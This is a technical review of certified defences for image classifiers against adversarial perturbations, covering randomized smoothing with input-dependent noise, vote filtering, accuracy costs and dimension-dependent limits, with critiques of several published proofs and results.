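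Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The detector rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. They compared it with a rule that rejects every image whose certified radius is below ε, which rejected 22%, 59%, 86% and 100% at the same values of ε. But a margin below √2·L·ε is the same condition as a radius, margin/(√2·L), below ε, so the two rules should reject almost the same images on one network. The calculations must have used different constants or margins, and the detector's lower rates need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

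An ordinary network has no useful known value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. Their simpler detector runs a short attack on the incoming image z, staying within ε, and obtains a nearby image z′. Write q(z′) for the lead that the original prediction still has at z′, which is negative if the label has changed. The estimate is

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

and the detector rejects the image if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), and the condition simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. So the detector rejects an image exactly when the defender's own attack reaches or crosses a decision boundary.

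This is a reasonable test, because an attacked image lies within ε of its original, which has a different label. A perfect search would therefore catch every successful attack, but it would also reject every clean image that an attacker could have altered successfully. The table gives the share of clean images that the simpler detector rejected.

| Dataset and network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
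|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 with ordinary training | 29.5% | 74.8% | 92.7% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 with adversarial training | 7.0% | 18.0% | 29.8% | not reported |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.0% | 24.6% | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 25.0% |

In these tests, the detector detected at least 97% of attacked images on the three ordinarily trained networks. It took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 3.8 seconds for a detector based on smoothing. A second version, which also moves the image towards higher confidence to improve the estimate of L, rejected similar numbers of clean images. At ε = 0.5, a detector for the ordinary VGG16 would reject nearly all clean images. Adversarial training reduces this to about 30%, but it changes the network's weights.

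The ImageNet rates are lower partly because the defender's search is weak. Each of its ten steps changes every pixel value by the same amount, which suits an L-infinity limit better than an L2 one. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that seeks the largest possible margin for a wrong label. At ε = 1.0, it changed the ResNet-50's label for 70.3% of images, compared with 45.8% for the standard attack. A defender with an equally strong search would reject more clean images than the table shows.

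The stronger attack evaded the simpler detector more often than the standard attack did. At ε = 0.1, the detector caught 87.4% of the images altered by the stronger attack, compared with 99.5% for the standard one. Few attacks succeed at such a small ε, so only 1.8% of all attempts both changed the label and escaped detection. The highest value of this rate at any ε was 2.8%.

Zhang and colleagues count a rejection as certified if L′ is at least as large as the slope the inequality requires between the attacked image and its original. Under the standard attack, 20% to 43% of successful attacks on the ResNet-50 met this condition with the simpler detector, and 64% to 80% met the corresponding condition with the second version. But checking either condition requires the original image, which the defender doesn't have, so the defender can't tell which rejections are certified. Neither detector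 guarantees that an image it accepts hasn't been attacked.

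## Can smoothing adapt to each input without losing its guarantee?

Standard smoothing applies one noise level to every image, which sets the same trade-off between accuracy and radius for all of them. But the best level differs between images. An image far inside its decision region keeps its label under heavy noise, while one near a boundary may keep it only under light noise.

A defender would therefore like to choose σ separately for each image. But the smoothing theorem compares the votes at two points under the same noise, and if σ depends on the image, an attacker who changes the image may also change σ.

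### How the guarantee breaks

Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example shows the problem. The base classifier returns −1 between −0.61 and 0.61, and +1 everywhere else. Suppose the defender tries both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 on each input and keeps whichever gives the larger radius.

| Input | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −1, radius 0.22 | +1, radius 0.17 | −1, radius 0.22 |
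| 0.45 | −1, radius 0.14 | +1, radius 0.20 | +1, radius 0.20 |

Each radius in the middle columns is correct for a classifier that uses that noise level for every input. But the two inputs are only 0.1 apart and get different labels, so both radii in the last column are wrong.

Adapting the noise to each input breaks a rule stated in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025): the predictions for the original and perturbed images must come from the same smoothed classifier, with the same noise distribution. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that several early methods had ignored this rule and reported certificates that their proofs didn't support.

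### Remembering earlier answers

Motasem Alfarra developed one of those early methods. The published version, *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), adds a memory to repair it. For each input, the method starts from the training noise level and adjusts σ by gradient steps that increase the estimated radius. It certifies the input with the resulting σ, then stores the input, its label and its certified ball in that memory.

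If a new input's ball overlaps a stored ball with a different label, the method changes the new answer:

- If the new input lies inside the stored ball, it takes the stored label, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If it lies outside, it keeps its label, and its ball shrinks until the two no longer overlap.

In the example above, if 0.35 arrives first, the memory holds the label −1 with radius 0.22. The input 0.45 then also gets −1, with a radius of 0.12. If 0.45 arrives first, both inputs get +1. The answers no longer contradict each other, but they depend on the order of the queries.

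Súkeník and colleagues argue that an attacker could exploit this by choosing the order of the inputs. They were criticising an earlier method with a similar memory, and added that restarting such a system erases its past guarantees. A camera that controls entry to a secure building would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* adds that the system can't process inputs in parallel, because each answer may depend on the one before.

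For networks trained on noise in the standard way, choosing σ for each image raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. The comparison slightly favours the adaptive method because Alfarra and colleagues also picked the number of gradient steps that worked best for it.

The memory never changed an answer in these tests, since no two test images with different labels had overlapping balls. Alfarra and colleagues suggest this is mainly because the images are far apart. But an attacker's image lies close to its original, so the tests don't show how often the optimised radii would fail without the memory.

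More seriously, a certificate that relies on the memory is much weaker evidence of robustness than an ordinary one. The memory makes the guarantee true by preventing later answers from contradicting earlier ones, and Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that this would work in principle with any choice of radius. A defender could take a network with no smoothing and declare a radius of 0.5 for every image. On a benchmark whose images are far apart, its certified accuracy at 0.5 would be about the same as its ordinary accuracy. And if an attacked image arrives before its original, the memory stores the wrong label and later applies it to the original too.

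### Noise that changes slowly

Súkeník and colleagues looked for a proof that needs no memory. They allow σ to vary with the input but limit how fast it can change:

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖

With r = 0.01, for example, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes σ by at most about 1%.

They then repeat the standard proof with noise level σ₀ at the original point and σ₁ at the attacked one. When the two levels differ, the worst-case base classifier separates the labels with a sphere instead of a flat surface. The rival label is inside the sphere if σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, and outside if it is larger.

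This makes the number of dimensions matter. In N dimensions, the length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√N, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the typical length is 27.7 and the standard deviation is 0.35. Lowering σ by 5% reduces the typical length to 26.3, a drop of about four standard deviations. The two sets of noisy copies then hardly overlap, even if they have the same centre. The proof therefore has to cover base classifiers that give one label to copies with longer noise and another to copies with shorter noise.

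If σ₁ is below σ₀, this approach can't certify the attacked point when

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − pA)/N))

where pA is the top label's share of the vote. For CIFAR-10 and a share of 99.9%, the right-hand side is 0.951. A slightly sharper version of the limit gives 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for ImageNet. These limits apply even when the attacker has barely moved the image, and a useful radius requires the two levels to be closer still. The noise level must therefore be almost constant around each image.

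Súkeník and colleagues set σ according to the input's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, with more noise for isolated inputs. On CIFAR-10 this improved certified accuracy when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, mostly by making the sudden drop to zero at the largest radius more gradual. At 0.5 it was generally worse than constant noise. Accuracy without an attack did not change significantly at any level. Numerical problems prevented them from using the method on ImageNet.

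They also prove that, for the same σ₀ and vote, the new certificate is never larger than the constant-noise one, so any gain must come from choosing a better σ₀ for the image.

### Certifying the choice of noise level

The noise level σ can differ greatly between distant images if it stays constant around each one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a second network to choose σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The defender smooths this second network with a fixed noise level, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius within which its choice can't change. Because σ is constant within that radius, the theorem can also give a radius for the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

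The method needs no memory, and the order of the queries doesn't matter. Each of the two certificates has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so the method halves the usual failure rate allowed for each. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with one-step diffusion denoising, where the method chose between two noise levels. "Multiscale" is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level that can certify the image.

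| Method | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, classifier untouched | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, classifier untouched | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen σ, classifier untouched | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Chosen σ, classifier fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
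| Multiscale, denoiser fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |

A perfect choice of σ for every image would at least match the better fixed level at every radius. The actual method does worse than the better fixed level at every radius in the table, even after fine-tuning. The second network sometimes picks a poor level, and its own certificate is sometimes the smaller of the two. The defender gets one classifier with reasonable results at both small and large radii. Someone who mainly cares about radii up to 1.5 would do better with a fixed σ of 0.5.

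### Adapting to a noisy copy

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) let the defender adapt to a noisy copy of the image instead of the image itself. The defender adds noise at level σ₁ and uses the result to decide how to process the original image before adding fresh noise at level σ₂. The base classifier receives both noisy results, and each run of this procedure counts as one vote.

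The proof again uses differential privacy, but in a newer form that describes Gaussian noise exactly. For a single step, it gives the same radius as Cohen and colleagues' theorem. It also covers a series of steps that each depend on the noisy results of earlier ones, much as an analyst might choose a second question about a database after seeing a noisy answer to the first.

An attack of length d moves the first noisy cloud by d/σ₁, measured in units of its own noise, and the second by d/σ₂. The theory combines these shifts as √(d²/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²). Together the steps therefore give the same protection as a single step at the level σ that satisfies

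1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Two steps at σ = 0.71, for example, are equivalent to one at σ = 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies at σ = 0.71 also leaves noise of 0.5, so adapting the second step to the first doesn't reduce the radius for a given vote.

Lyu and colleagues use this to remove irrelevant parts of the image. A network uses the first noisy copy to produce a mask w, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the image by the mask before adding noise. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to ε can move the masked image by an L2 distance of at most ε‖w‖, compared with ε√d without a mask, where d is the number of pixel values. The second step can reduce its noise in the same proportion. If the mask keeps a quarter of the image, the noise on the kept part falls to about 0.63σ after the two copies are averaged.

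The reduction works only for L-infinity attacks, because an attacker with an L2 budget could concentrate the whole perturbation on the pixels that the mask keeps.

The gains depend on how much of the image is irrelevant. In one test, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. In another, the classifier had to decide whether the mouth was slightly open in pictures from CelebA, a dataset of faces.

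| Test | L-infinity radius | Ordinary smoothing | Adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 without background, σ = 1.0 | 0 | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 on a 96 × 96 background, σ = 1.0 | 0 | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| CelebA, σ = 0.5 | 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.001 | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 0.005 | 21.7% | 23.1% |

The CIFAR-10 rows use 200 images and give accuracy without an attack. The certified radii are small, since a radius of 0.004 is about one brightness level out of 255.

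The ImageNet gains also required training the classifier together with the mask network. When Lyu and colleagues kept a noise-trained classifier fixed and trained only the mask network, certified accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary smoothing. The method therefore helps little if an existing classifier must be kept, unless the relevant part of each image is small. It also took about twice as long, 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 12.

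### Mixing noise levels

Another idea is to give every image the same blend of light and heavy noise. This avoids the original trap, because the noise distribution doesn't depend on the input. Rostermundt and Anderson, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing* (2025), claim a radius of

R = (σ_max/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where σ_max is the heaviest level in the blend, and pA and pB are the vote shares of the top two labels.

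However, their proof defines the blend as the sum of several independent Gaussian noises, and such a sum is a single, wider Gaussian. For example, adding noise with σ = 0.3 to noise with σ = 0.4 gives noise with σ = 0.5. The new formula is valid in that case but uses σ = 0.4, whereas the ordinary theorem allows σ = 0.5 for the same vote.

The formula is wrong for a mixture in the usual sense, which draws one noise level at random for each noisy copy. For example, a point might lie 0.25 from a linear classifier's boundary, with each copy equally likely to have noise at level 0.25 or 0.5. The correct label then gets the average of Φ(1) and Φ(0.5), which is 76.6% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.727, or about 0.36. But symmetric noise does not move a linear classifier's boundary, so the true distance is still 0.25.

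Rostermundt and Anderson report much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at intermediate radii, with clean accuracy close to that of the heaviest noise level alone. They used up to 100 levels between 0.25 and 0.5. The sum of 100 such noises would have a σ of about 3.8, which would leave almost nothing of a CIFAR-10 image. The experiments must therefore have drawn one level per copy, which the proof doesn't cover. The certificates aren't valid, and the gains are what one would expect when a formula treats votes cast under light noise as if the noise had been heavy.

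### Discarding uncertain votes

A defender can also keep σ constant and discard the noisy copies on which the base classifier has low confidence, since heavy noise makes some copies unrecognisable. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate.

Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies of an image, and 90% of the remaining copies are votes for one label. Those votes come from only 9% of all the copies. The smoothing theorem limits how fast a share of all the copies can change as the image changes. It does not directly limit a share of the remaining copies, because changing the image changes both the number of votes for the label and the number of copies that remain.

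Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. The base classifier has more than 90% confidence in label 0 for inputs below −1 and in label 1 for inputs above 1. The filter discards everything in between.

1. Centre the noise at −0.1. A copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136.
2. Label 0 therefore has 0.184/(0.184 + 0.136) = 0.576 of the surviving votes.
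3. The ordinary two-class formula turns this share into a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.191.
4. By symmetry, the two labels tie when the centre is at 0. The true distance to the boundary is 0.1.

An attacker who moves the centre to 0.01 changes the label after travelling 0.11, well inside the claimed radius.

A stricter filter makes the error worse. If it keeps only copies below −4 or above 4, label 0 has 90% of the surviving votes when the centre is about 0.26 from the boundary, but the formula gives a radius of 1.28. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of surviving votes between one half and 1, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the image, so that share alone can't certify any radius.

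The remedy is to count the discarded copies in the total. The defender estimates each label's share of all noisy copies and puts the top two shares into the general formula. In the counterexample this gives

½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

which is exactly the true distance. The predicted label doesn't change, because dividing every count by the same total leaves the order of the labels as it was. The remedy also needs no extra runs of the classifier. The certified radius can shrink a great deal, though. With two labels and σ = 0.5, a label with 9% of all copies against a rival's 1% has a radius of about 0.25, while the surviving share of 90% would have claimed 0.64.

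Filtering preserves the guarantee when the set of retained points is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two retained points stays inside the set. Khilji and colleagues prove that the ordinary formula then works with each class's share of the surviving copies. A filter can safely discard noisy copies with pixel values outside the valid range, because the valid images form a cube, which is convex. The confidence filter in the counterexample retains two separate regions, so its set isn't convex and the proof doesn't apply.

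The error also occurs in published software. Khilji and colleagues examined AuditVotes, a released smoothing system that keeps a noisy copy only if the top label's probability is above 0.9. Its code puts the surviving share into the ordinary formula. When they ran its CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25 on all 10,000 test images, the filter kept about half of the noisy copies on average.

| Calculation | Images reported as certified at radius 0.5 |
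|---|---|
| Surviving share in the ordinary formula | 60.1% |
| Discarded copies counted in the total | 32.0% |
| No filtering | 39.2% |

To test whether the released radii were false, they searched for label changes near 128 images chosen without looking at the network's output. For 12 of the images, the label changed inside the claimed radius, at 86% to 99% of that distance, and they confirmed each change with fresh noisy copies. The search may have missed others, and 128 images are too few to estimate how common such failures are.

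When the certificates are valid, the filter no longer helps in this system. Khilji and colleagues compared nine confidence thresholds on development images, and the best one discarded nothing.

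## What accuracy does smoothing give up, and why does dimension matter?

The certified radius is σ times a number that depends only on the vote, so a defender can enlarge the radius by adding more noise. But noise also hides the details that distinguish classes, which makes the vote closer and the radius smaller. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) measured both effects on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. They trained networks on noisy images at several noise levels and smoothed each network with the level it was trained on.

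| Noise level σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Mean radius, correct images only | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Among correctly labelled images, the mean radius keeps growing with σ. The last column gives the mean over all images, with mislabelled ones counted as zero, and it peaks at around σ = 0.5. Classes also lose accuracy at very different rates. Accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, where accuracy on ships was still 68%.

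### Why some decision regions shrink

Smoothing gives each point the majority label of its surroundings. This leaves a flat boundary where it is, as in the earlier linear example, but moves an outward bulge inwards, because a point on the bulge has more of the other class around it.

Suppose class A consists of all points in a plane whose two coordinates are both positive. At the corner of this region, only a quarter of the noisy copies get label A. Along the diagonal, A reaches half of the votes 0.77σ from the corner, so doubling the noise doubles the distance lost along that line. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that cones in any number of dimensions also recede by a distance proportional to σ. With two classes, smoothing removes the tip of every cone narrower than a half-space.

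Smoothing can make a region enclosed on all sides vanish. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the base classifier returns −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 everywhere else. At σ = 0.5 the smoothed classifier still returns −1 between −0.60 and 0.60, but at σ = 1 it never does. The σ at which a region vanishes falls as dimensions are added, because the typical length of the noise is σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it would vanish at about σ = 0.018.

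They also prove that if a class's region lies entirely within the range of valid images, no point in it can be certified once σ reaches 0.708, in any number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet images at σ = 1.0 with networks trained on noise, so those networks' decision regions must extend well outside that range. At that noise level, practically every noisy copy has some pixel values below black or above white, and the vote depends on how the network labels these invalid images.

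Nothing in training without noise makes a network extend its regions in this way. Without smoothing, one CIFAR-10 network trained like this was at least 78% accurate on every class. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, its accuracy was 72% on the best class and zero on at least three quarters of the classes. On ImageNet, the same noise reduced the median class accuracy from 78% to 10%.

Training on noise helps by enlarging the regions of compact classes, but it doesn't exactly cancel the shrinkage. In experiments by Mohapatra and colleagues at σ = 0.5, training on ten noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 51%, but training on fifty reduced it to zero. A defender should therefore check a smoothed classifier's accuracy on each class, since the classifier can have reasonable average accuracy and still almost never return one of the classes.

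### From an L2 radius to single pixels

An attacker who may change every pixel value by ε can move the image an L2 distance of ε√d. A certified L2 radius of R therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only

R/√d

For R = 0.5, R/√d is about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where d is 150,528, it is about 0.33 of a level, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

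Covering every change within the common L-infinity limit of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying 12.2 would therefore take a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Even a radius of 3.0, which the best denoiser pipelines certify for between a quarter and a third of ImageNet images, covers changes of only two brightness levels at every pixel.

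For some classifiers, dividing the L2 radius by the square root of the dimension gives the exact L-infinity radius. The linear classifier in the first section, with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, has an L2 radius of 1 and an L-infinity radius of 0.01, which is 1/√10,000. A better guarantee for every base classifier would need a different kind of noise.

### Can another kind of noise do better?

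For some distances, a different noise distribution can certify more images. One example is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values between two images. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that noise drawn uniformly from a cube works well against L1 attacks. On ImageNet, it certified 55% of images at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 48% and 14% for the Laplace noise used previously.

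For L-infinity attacks, three papers from 2020 found that changing the noise can't remove the factor of 1/√d. The simplest proof is by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that every pixel value gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two labels and the leading label, A, has a share p of the votes. The proof constructs a base classifier that has this share but is easy to attack:

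1. Let the base classifier add up the changes to all the pixel values and return A if the total is at most s. Choose s so that A gets a share p of the votes at the original image.
2. The total of the noise has standard deviation σ√d, because the variances of independent values add up.
3. An attacker who raises every pixel value by ε shifts this total by dε. A loses its majority once dε exceeds s.
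4. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Here it implies that s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p)).

Dividing by d gives the largest L-infinity radius that anyone can certify from the vote:

ε ≤ σ/√(2d(1 − p))

When the top class gets 90% of the votes, the limit on the L-infinity radius is 2.24σ/√d, while Gaussian smoothing certifies 1.28σ/√d. The shape of the noise hardly matters because the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube, which did well against L1 attacks, does worse here because its L-infinity radius falls in proportion to 1/d, even if the vote is unanimous.

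The noise on different pixels doesn't have to be independent, however. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any distribution. They require that, for every base classifier, a label that leads by more than λ keeps its place throughout an L-infinity distance of ε. The noise cloud must then overlap substantially with a copy of itself shifted by any permitted perturbation. At least d/2 of these perturbations are both long and at right angles to one another, so the cloud has to be wide in many directions. The average squared noise per pixel value must be at least

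ε²d(1 − λ)/(800λ²)

The noise must therefore grow in proportion to √d, but the constant of 800 is very conservative, and Blum and colleagues did not try to improve it. For ε = 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the formula requires a noise level of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. With two classes, Gaussian smoothing would need noise levels of 2.6 and 18. On its own, this theorem does not rule out a distribution that needs about 30 times less noise than the Gaussian. For independent noise, the bound from Kumar and colleagues limits the possible improvement to a factor of about two.

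Yang and colleagues prove the most general of these results. Their theorem covers every smoothing scheme, including those whose noise varies with the input, under two assumptions. The first is that a label with a vote share of at least ½ + s must keep at least half of the votes at any point within ε. The second is that, for any two images at least 1 apart, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least ℓ, since otherwise the noise has made the images indistinguishable. If s is small enough relative to ℓ, the L-infinity radius ε is at most a constant divided by √d. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so we can't use it to calculate how large a radius is possible on a particular dataset. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on d, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor in this setting.

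A related bound for L2 does not make a fixed radius harder to certify on larger images, provided the noise level per pixel stays fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes the bound from a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues, which covers any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. The theorem limits the L2 radius to roughly 5/√d times the length that a share p of the noise vectors stay below. The paper concludes that the L2 radius diminishes as d grows. But at a fixed noise level per pixel, the length of the noise grows in proportion to √d, which cancels the 1/√d factor and keeps the limit for Gaussian noise close to 5σ.

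### Larger images tolerate more noise

All these limits are proportional to σ, and a larger image of the same scene stays recognisable under heavier noise. Cohen and colleagues show this with a classifier that first averages each block of two by two pixels. The average of four independent noise values has half the standard deviation of one, so the classifier can double σ on the larger image and still get the same votes as on the smaller one, which doubles its certified L2 radius.

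Doubling an image's width and height doubles √d, so the L-infinity radius R/√d stays the same if the defender doubles σ and R doubles with it. Higher resolution therefore doesn't by itself weaken the guarantee. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 would allow seven times the noise, and an L2 radius of 0.5 on the small image would become 3.5 on the large one. Both correspond to an L-infinity radius of 2.3 brightness levels.

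Current ImageNet classifiers don't achieve this. A change of two brightness levels in every pixel has an L2 size of about 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. At these radii, the best denoiser pipelines certify roughly two thirds of CIFAR-10 images but fewer than a third of ImageNet images. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, and separating dog breeds may require detail that the averaging destroys. Another option is to smooth in fewer dimensions, as Pfrommer and colleagues do, though their L2 radius is about the same as before.

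### Does the limit come from smoothing or from the certificate?

All the proofs above rely on a worst-case base classifier, such as the one that adds up pixel values. A real network with the same vote share may be far more robust, but a certificate based only on that share is the same for both. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the limits therefore come from current certificates and not from smoothing itself.

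They illustrate this with noise drawn uniformly from a ball. If the ball has radius 1 and an attacker moves the image by 0.1, the balls around the original and attacked images share 92.5% of their volume in three dimensions but only 0.6% in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the base classifier returns the right label everywhere except in a vanishingly thin cone. The right label then gets almost all the votes both before and after the attack. But a certificate based only on the original vote share must allow for the label being wrong everywhere outside the original ball, so it guarantees only 0.6% of the votes after the attack.

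Ettedgui and colleagues also tested real networks for this problem. They proved that if the certificate is exact for an image, the label's share must fall as the ball grows. In CIFAR-10 networks trained on uniform noise, the share rose as the ball grew for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The certificates for those images were therefore too small, although the test doesn't measure by how much.

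In principle, a defender can close the gap by measuring the vote under many other kinds of noise. The defender uses the extra noise only to learn about the base classifier, so the predictions and their accuracy don't change. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough measurements bring the certificate as close as desired to the true answer. However, the number of measurements in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension, and they did not build a working version for images. Two measurements are enough if the defender already knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at a known point, but no one knows this about a deep network.

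### Adding the gradient

The gradient of the vote share, meaning how fast the share changes as the image changes, also provides useful information and takes less computation to obtain. In the standard proof, the worst base classifier is a half-space, whose vote share falls as fast as the theorem allows. If the measured gradient is smaller than the half-space's would be, the base classifier can't be a half-space, and the certified radius can grow.

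In 2020, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues worked out the new radius in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. The worst classifier now returns the leading label in a slab between two parallel surfaces. The vote share and the gradient determine the positions of these surfaces. If the leading label has 80% of the votes and the gradient is zero, the image sits in the middle of the slab and the radius is 1.27σ instead of 0.84σ. With 99% of the votes, the radius increases only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ.

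They also explain why the impossibility results don't apply to such certificates. Under Gaussian noise, the vote share is such a smooth function of the image that all its derivatives at a single point together determine it everywhere. A defender who knew all these derivatives could calculate the exact region where the leading label keeps more than half of the votes.

Estimating even the first derivative is hard because the number of noisy copies needed for the full gradient grows with the number of pixel values, reaching about 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, so Mohapatra and colleagues designed a more efficient way to estimate it. The L2 gains were still marginal with 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. The method helped more against L1 attacks and against attacks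 that change only the red channel. For L-infinity, it gave a small improvement on CIFAR-10 using four million copies per image.

### Adding a second noise distribution

Double sampling also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) smooth with a generalised Gaussian, which multiplies the ordinary Gaussian density by a negative power of the noise's length and so makes shorter noise more likely. The second distribution can be the same noise cut off at a maximum length, or the same kind of noise with a different standard deviation. The certificate then has to hold only for base classifiers that match both vote shares.

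Their main theorem assumes that the base classifier is right on essentially all noisy copies whose noise is shorter than a chosen length, such as the median length of Gaussian noise. If d is large enough, the certified L2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. For an ImageNet-sized image, this would be 7.8σ, twice the most that the standard method can certify from 100,000 unanimous votes. The matching L-infinity radius would be 0.02σ, which doesn't shrink as images get larger.

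However, no finite sample can show that a network is never wrong on short noise, and allowing for sampling error quickly reduces the growth. The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained on generalised Gaussian noise. Both methods used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and double sampling split them equally between the two distributions.

| Dataset and certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
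|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one distribution | 41.3% | 18.9% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two distributions | 42.7% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, one distribution | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet, two distributions | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |

The second distribution helped at nearly every radius, but the comparison covers only certificates for generalised Gaussian noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise and the standard certificate, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training methods still does as well or slightly better. So far, the second distribution mostly recovers the accuracy lost by using generalised Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues suggest that training designed for double sampling could change this.

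### Certified and measured robustness

Smoothed classifiers usually resist attacks at distances well beyond their certified radii. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, attribute part of this gap to statistics and part to the smoothness of the base classifier.

The statistical part comes from the standard procedure giving all the remaining votes to a single rival, so that it abstains when the leading label has less than half. Estimating every label's share separately would avoid this, but on ImageNet it would divide the permitted failure rate among 1,000 labels. Delattre and colleagues instead use a first sample to sort the labels into groups, usually three to five, and divide the failure rate among those. On ImageNet, the standard procedure did better than separate estimates at small radii and worse at large ones. Grouping was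 a compromise between the two, but it didn't fully explain the gap.

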